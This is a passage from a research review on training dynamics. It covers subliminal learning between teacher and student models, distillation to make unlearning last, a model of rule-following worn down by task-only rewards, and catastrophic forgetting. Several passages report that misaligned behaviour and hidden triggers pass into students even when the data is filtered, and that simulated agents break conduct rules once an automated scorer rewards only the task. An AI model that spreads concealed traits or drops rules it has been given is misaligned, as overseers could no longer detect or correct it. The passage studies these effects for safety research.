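The size of the effect depends on how the student trains. Nief and colleagues mostly used LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. The *rank* of the correction limits how complex it can be. The student mentioned wolves 20.8% of the time at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. When they trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared, so they concluded it was an artefact of LoRA.

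That conclusion was too strong. Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data*, found the effect at every rank and when training all the weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, also found it when training all the weights of a small model.

Nief and colleagues' other main finding is that the preference depends on the prompt. They trained their students with Qwen's default system prompt. When tested without it, the rank-32 student mentioned wolves only 12.9% of the time. A test with a different prompt from the one used in training could therefore miss a preference the student has.

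It is also unclear how much of the preference the student acquires. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that when the teacher loves owls, we can't tell whether the student has acquired the preference or only the concept of an owl. A teacher that dislikes owls would help separate the two.

### Why a shared starting model helps

According to Tang and colleagues' summary, Cloud and colleagues also proved that, under suitable conditions, a student with the same starting weights as its teacher moves in the teacher's direction when it trains on the teacher's outputs.

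For small changes and a squared-error loss, the argument is short. Let Δ be the change in weights that gave the teacher its preference, and let the matrix J describe how the outputs on number prompts respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by JΔ. One training step with learning rate η moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, and the overlap between this move and the teacher's change is

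Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²

which can't be negative. The subject of the prompts doesn't come into it.

Suppose a model has only two weights, a and b. Its score for writing a 7 next is 3a + b, and its score for naming wolves is a + 2b. Training the teacher to favor wolves raises a by 1 and b by 2, so both scores rise by 5. The student is trained only to match the teacher's score for a 7. Gradient descent changes the student's weights in the ratio 3 to 1, so a rises by 1.5 and b by 0.5. The student's score for naming wolves then rises by 2.5, although it was never trained on wolves.

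A student with different starting weights might have a score for a 7 that changes with a and b as 3a − 2b. To match the teacher, it raises a by about 1.15 and lowers b by about 0.77, which lowers its score for wolves by about 0.4. The overlap can still be positive, but it is no longer guaranteed to be.

Tang and colleagues tested how much a shared starting point matters, using families of small models that differ in known ways. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference. The table gives the share of students that were more likely than every control to name the target animal, and the median rise in that probability among those students.

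| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different in both | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Sharing starting weights therefore helps a great deal but isn't required. In the fourth row, 5,010 students beat every control, while chance alone would rarely have produced more than 586. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came only after long training that also damaged the students' general language ability, so ordinary distillation may pass on less. Shared training texts can also matter more than shared starting weights. Among the OLMo models, the median rise was 3.4 points for pairs with the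 same training texts but different starting weights, and 2.1 points for pairs with the same starting weights but different texts.

A *steering vector* is a fixed vector added to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that the teacher's prompt has much the same effect as such a vector, and that training on the numbers gives the student a similar one. When they reset the student's activity along that direction to the original model's, more than half of the acquired preference went away.

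This also explains why some preferences don't transfer to the student. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, neither adding the vector nor training on the numbers made the model favour the animal. Blank and colleagues argue that the effect rarely crosses between models because each model represents an animal by a different direction. Their evidence for this is indirect. They found that OLMo's vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers, but they did not report training an OLMo student on those numbers.

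A teacher that prefers wolves may pass on that preference by writing some numbers slightly more often or in a slightly different order, depending on the model. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the training data with a random draw that kept only the teacher's overall frequencies. Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, but OLMo students acquired only 5% to 36%. Cloud and colleagues had earlier found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect in larger chat models.

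### When the teacher gives probabilities

Tang and colleagues also tried on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores the student's own text. They had students continue ordinary documents and screened out any text that mentioned the target animal. A preference for bears still passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In a separate comparison of Pythia models, pairs in which teacher and student shared a model had no consistent advantage over pairs in which they didn't.

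This is easier to explain than the experiment with numbers, because the teacher gives a probability for "bear" at every position, even if the word never appears, and the student learns to match it. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the loss, the transfer fell sharply, and it almost disappeared between two Pythia models of different sizes.

More serious traits can pass in the same way. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misaligned behaviour reached students even when the teacher only scored the students' own tokens. The teacher determined which kinds of tasks showed the behaviour most strongly, and the data determined how much of it the student acquired. Filtering the training text for signs of a trait therefore isn't enough to keep it out.

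### Abilities that a fresh student does not get

Developers sometimes don't want a student to pick up one of its teacher's abilities. *Unlearning* is training meant to remove an ability from a model, but it usually only suppresses the ability, and a little fine-tuning brings it back. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), including Cloud, found that distillation can make the removal last.

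Researchers trained one small model on English and Korean, and a second, the "oracle", on English alone. They then trained two students, one starting from the bilingual model and the other from random weights, to imitate the oracle's predictions on text in both languages until both students matched it almost perfectly. When the students then trained on Korean for 500 steps, the one that started from the bilingual model relearned it quickly, while the one that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle. The same thing happened with multiplication and division in models that also knew addition and subtraction.

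An oracle is rarely available, so Lee and colleagues next applied ordinary unlearning to the bilingual model and used the result as the teacher. Fresh students again relearned the suppressed ability much more slowly than their teachers did. The effect was weaker when unlearning had suppressed less of the ability. In arithmetic, one method left its teacher with 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division, compared with 1.3% for another, and the first method's student resisted relearning less.

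Starting weights partly explain why a student can pick up a teacher's preference from unrelated numbers, as in subliminal learning, yet fail to pick up Korean from a teacher that once knew it. The fresh student did not share its teacher's starting weights and had no Korean of its own. The oracle never knew any Korean, so the bilingual student can't have learned it from the oracle and must have kept it in its own weights.

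Learning Korean also requires more information from the teacher than learning a preference for wolves. Qwen already has a concept of wolves, so a small push towards them is enough to change its answers. Korean requires a large vocabulary and a grammar, and the outputs of a teacher whose Korean has been suppressed contain little of either. But this can't be the whole explanation, because *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* mentions studies in which abilities and hidden triggers also passed subliminally.

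Tang and colleagues' tests on partly pretrained models support the idea that a student needs some existing knowledge before it can acquire a teacher's preference. Fully trained teachers passed almost none of their preference for bears to a student that was 2,000 steps into its 143,000 steps of pretraining, but students could acquire it from about step 4,000. A student that starts from random weights would also pass that point during a long distillation, so starting from scratch may not protect it from a preference the teacher still has. Lee and colleagues tested only abilities that they had first suppressed in the teacher.

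Training a fresh student is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and letting it recover by distillation. They mix its weights with random noise N:

θ_student = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβN

With α = 0 the student is unchanged, and with α = β = 1 it starts from scratch. Settings in between save computation but allow faster relearning. At its strongest setting, this method matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation.

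### Style and ability

A few years ago, imitation seemed to pass on little ability. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) studied open models trained to imitate stronger chatbots such as ChatGPT. The imitators picked up the chatbots' style and persona and followed instructions better than before, but they fell short of the chatbots in factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. People who rated the answers had trouble noticing these shortfalls.

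Later students have learned real skills from their teachers. Yu and colleagues' students learned household tasks, and Li, Qiang and colleagues' students learned to repair software. In both cases, the students practised the tasks themselves and got a signal at every step. They also had to learn only a particular kind of task, rather than match a stronger chatbot at everything. The 2023 paper itself attributed part of the failure to the large gap between the open models and ChatGPT.

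### A rule under contrary lessons

Later training can work against a disposition that a learner has already acquired. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models an agent that must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In the first phase, people decide which of the two to reward, and in some situations they never reward breaking the rule. In the second phase, an automated scorer rewards only completing the task.

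Their simplest learner counts. If it has had n_H lessons for the rule and then n lessons against it, it breaks the rule with probability

(α + n) / (α + β + n_H + n)

where α and β stand for imaginary lessons against and for the rule that it starts with. A uniform prior means one of each. Brennan and colleagues also describe a learner that forgets. Each new lesson moves its probability of breaking the rule a fixed fraction of the way towards 0 or 1, and they use a fraction of 0.1. The table shows both learners after 100 lessons for the rule.

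| Contrary lessons | Learner that counts | Learner that forgets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/102, about 1% | almost 0% |
| 1 | 2/103, about 2% | 10% |
| 10 | 11/112, about 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 101/202, exactly 50% | more than 99.9% |

The learner that counts needs one more contrary lesson to reach 50% for each extra lesson it got for the rule, while the learner that forgets never needs more than 7, however many lessons came before.

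The first violation comes much sooner than the halfway point. If someone checks one decision at each contrary lesson, the learner that counts is more likely than not to have broken the rule by the 12th lesson. That number of lessons grows only with the square root of n_H, so a hundred times as many lessons for the rule delay the first violation only about tenfold. The first violation comes even sooner when there are many copies of the same model. With 100 copies, the chance that at least one breaks the rule at the first check is 1 − (101/102)¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

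A designer who is sure of a rule can start the learner with a strong prior. With β = 10,000, it takes about 10,100 contrary lessons before the learner breaks the rule half the time, instead of 100 with a uniform prior. But the learner is then slow to discover a mistake in the rule. If people in fact reward breaking it 5% of the time, then after 1,000 lessons, 50 of them against the rule, the learner with the uniform prior breaks it 5.1% of the time and the one with the strong prior only 0.5%.

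### Networks with and without replay

Neural networks don't keep counts, so Brennan and colleagues tested whether small ones behave the same way. Each network had about 139 lessons from people in each of 144 situations, then about 21 task-only lessons in each. *Predicting* networks learned how often each action earns a reward and chose it that often. *Reward-seeking* networks used REINFORCE, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Networks with *replay* trained on random samples from their whole history, while those without it trained only on the newest lesson.

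The table shows how often the networks broke rules that people had never rewarded breaking. The last column gives results from a separate test, run before the task-only lessons, in which the task was worth twice as much as in any training situation.

| Network | After the task-only lessons | When the task was worth twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting, with replay | 12% | 9% |
| Predicting, no replay | more than 99% | 8% |
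| Reward-seeking, with replay | almost never | 69% |
| Reward-seeking, no replay | 100% | 83% |

The predicting network with replay behaved like the learner that counts, which ended up breaking the rules 13% of the time. This was expected, since about 13% of the lessons in its history (21 of 160) were contrary by then. Without replay, the predicting network broke the rules more than 97% of the time after three or four contrary lessons per situation. In further tests, giving it more lessons from people beforehand did not help. It broke the rules 50% of the time after a single contrary lesson per situation, whether it had had 14 earlier lessons or 1,389.

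The reward-seeking network with replay resisted the task-only training best, probably because following the rule still earned more reward in most of its history. But it broke the rule 69% of the time when the task became more valuable, so a rule that survives contrary training can still fail in an unfamiliar situation.

Replay preserves bad habits as well as good ones. When 14 task-only lessons per situation came before the lessons from people, the predicting network with replay still broke the rules about 10% of the time after 139 lessons from people. Without replay, the network's rate of rule-breaking fell below 10% almost immediately.

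These networks are tiny and learned the rules from rewards, without watching an expert. Brennan and colleagues propose a similar experiment on a language model but have not run it.

### What fine-tuning erases

Later training can also damage unrelated abilities, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates answers from an outside source. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and trained a robot model to pick up a can. They then tested abilities the models already had, such as the language model's general knowledge and programming.

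Among models that had learned equally well, reinforcement learning left older abilities almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning reduced them substantially. The reduction was greatest when the models were trained on mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses of older abilities.

To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues tested many possible predictors of forgetting. The best was KL(π₀ ‖ π), the KL divergence between the original policy π₀ and the new policy π, measured only on the new task.

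This number explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small experiment with images, regardless of training method, and 71% in the language models.

The small experiment shows how two equally good solutions can be different distances from the original network. The network sees a handwritten digit and is right if it names any even digit for an even one, or any odd digit for an odd one. Suppose that for one image of a 4, the original network answers "4" 50% of the time, "2" 10% of the time, and an odd digit 40% of the time. A new network could be right 99% of the time by cutting the odd answers to 1% and keeping "4" five times as common as "2", which gives a divergence of about 1.2. It could also be right 99% of the time by answering "2" 98% of the time and "4" 1% of the time, which gives a divergence of about 3.2.

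Reinforcement learning tends towards the nearer solution because the network trains on its own answers. If it outputs "4" more often than "2" and both earn the reward, training strengthens both. In supervised fine-tuning, the labels might all be "2", and the network then has to shift entirely to answering "2".

Shenfeld and colleagues checked this explanation by choosing labels as close as possible to the original network's answers. A network given supervised fine-tuning on those labels forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning. When the labels were instead answers from a network already trained by reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned network forgot roughly as little as one trained by reinforcement learning. A student can therefore imitate a teacher without losing much, provided the teacher's answers are close to what the student might have written. Kim and colleagues'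 model, which lost its habit of checking, had trained on answers much shorter and more confident than those it normally wrote.

Staying close to the original policy does not preserve an old lesson when new rewards contradict it. Brennan and colleagues' reward-seeking network also learned from its own choices, but without replay, it broke the rules every time after about 10 contrary lessons per situation. Any policy that did well with the automated scorer had to break the rules, so no policy near the original could both score well and keep them.

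A low score after fine-tuning does not prove the knowledge is gone. Lee and colleagues' bilingual student had learned to predict Korean text as badly as a model that had never seen any, yet it needed only a little training to recover the language. Shenfeld and colleagues tested their models after training on the new task but did not report how fast the lost abilities came back.
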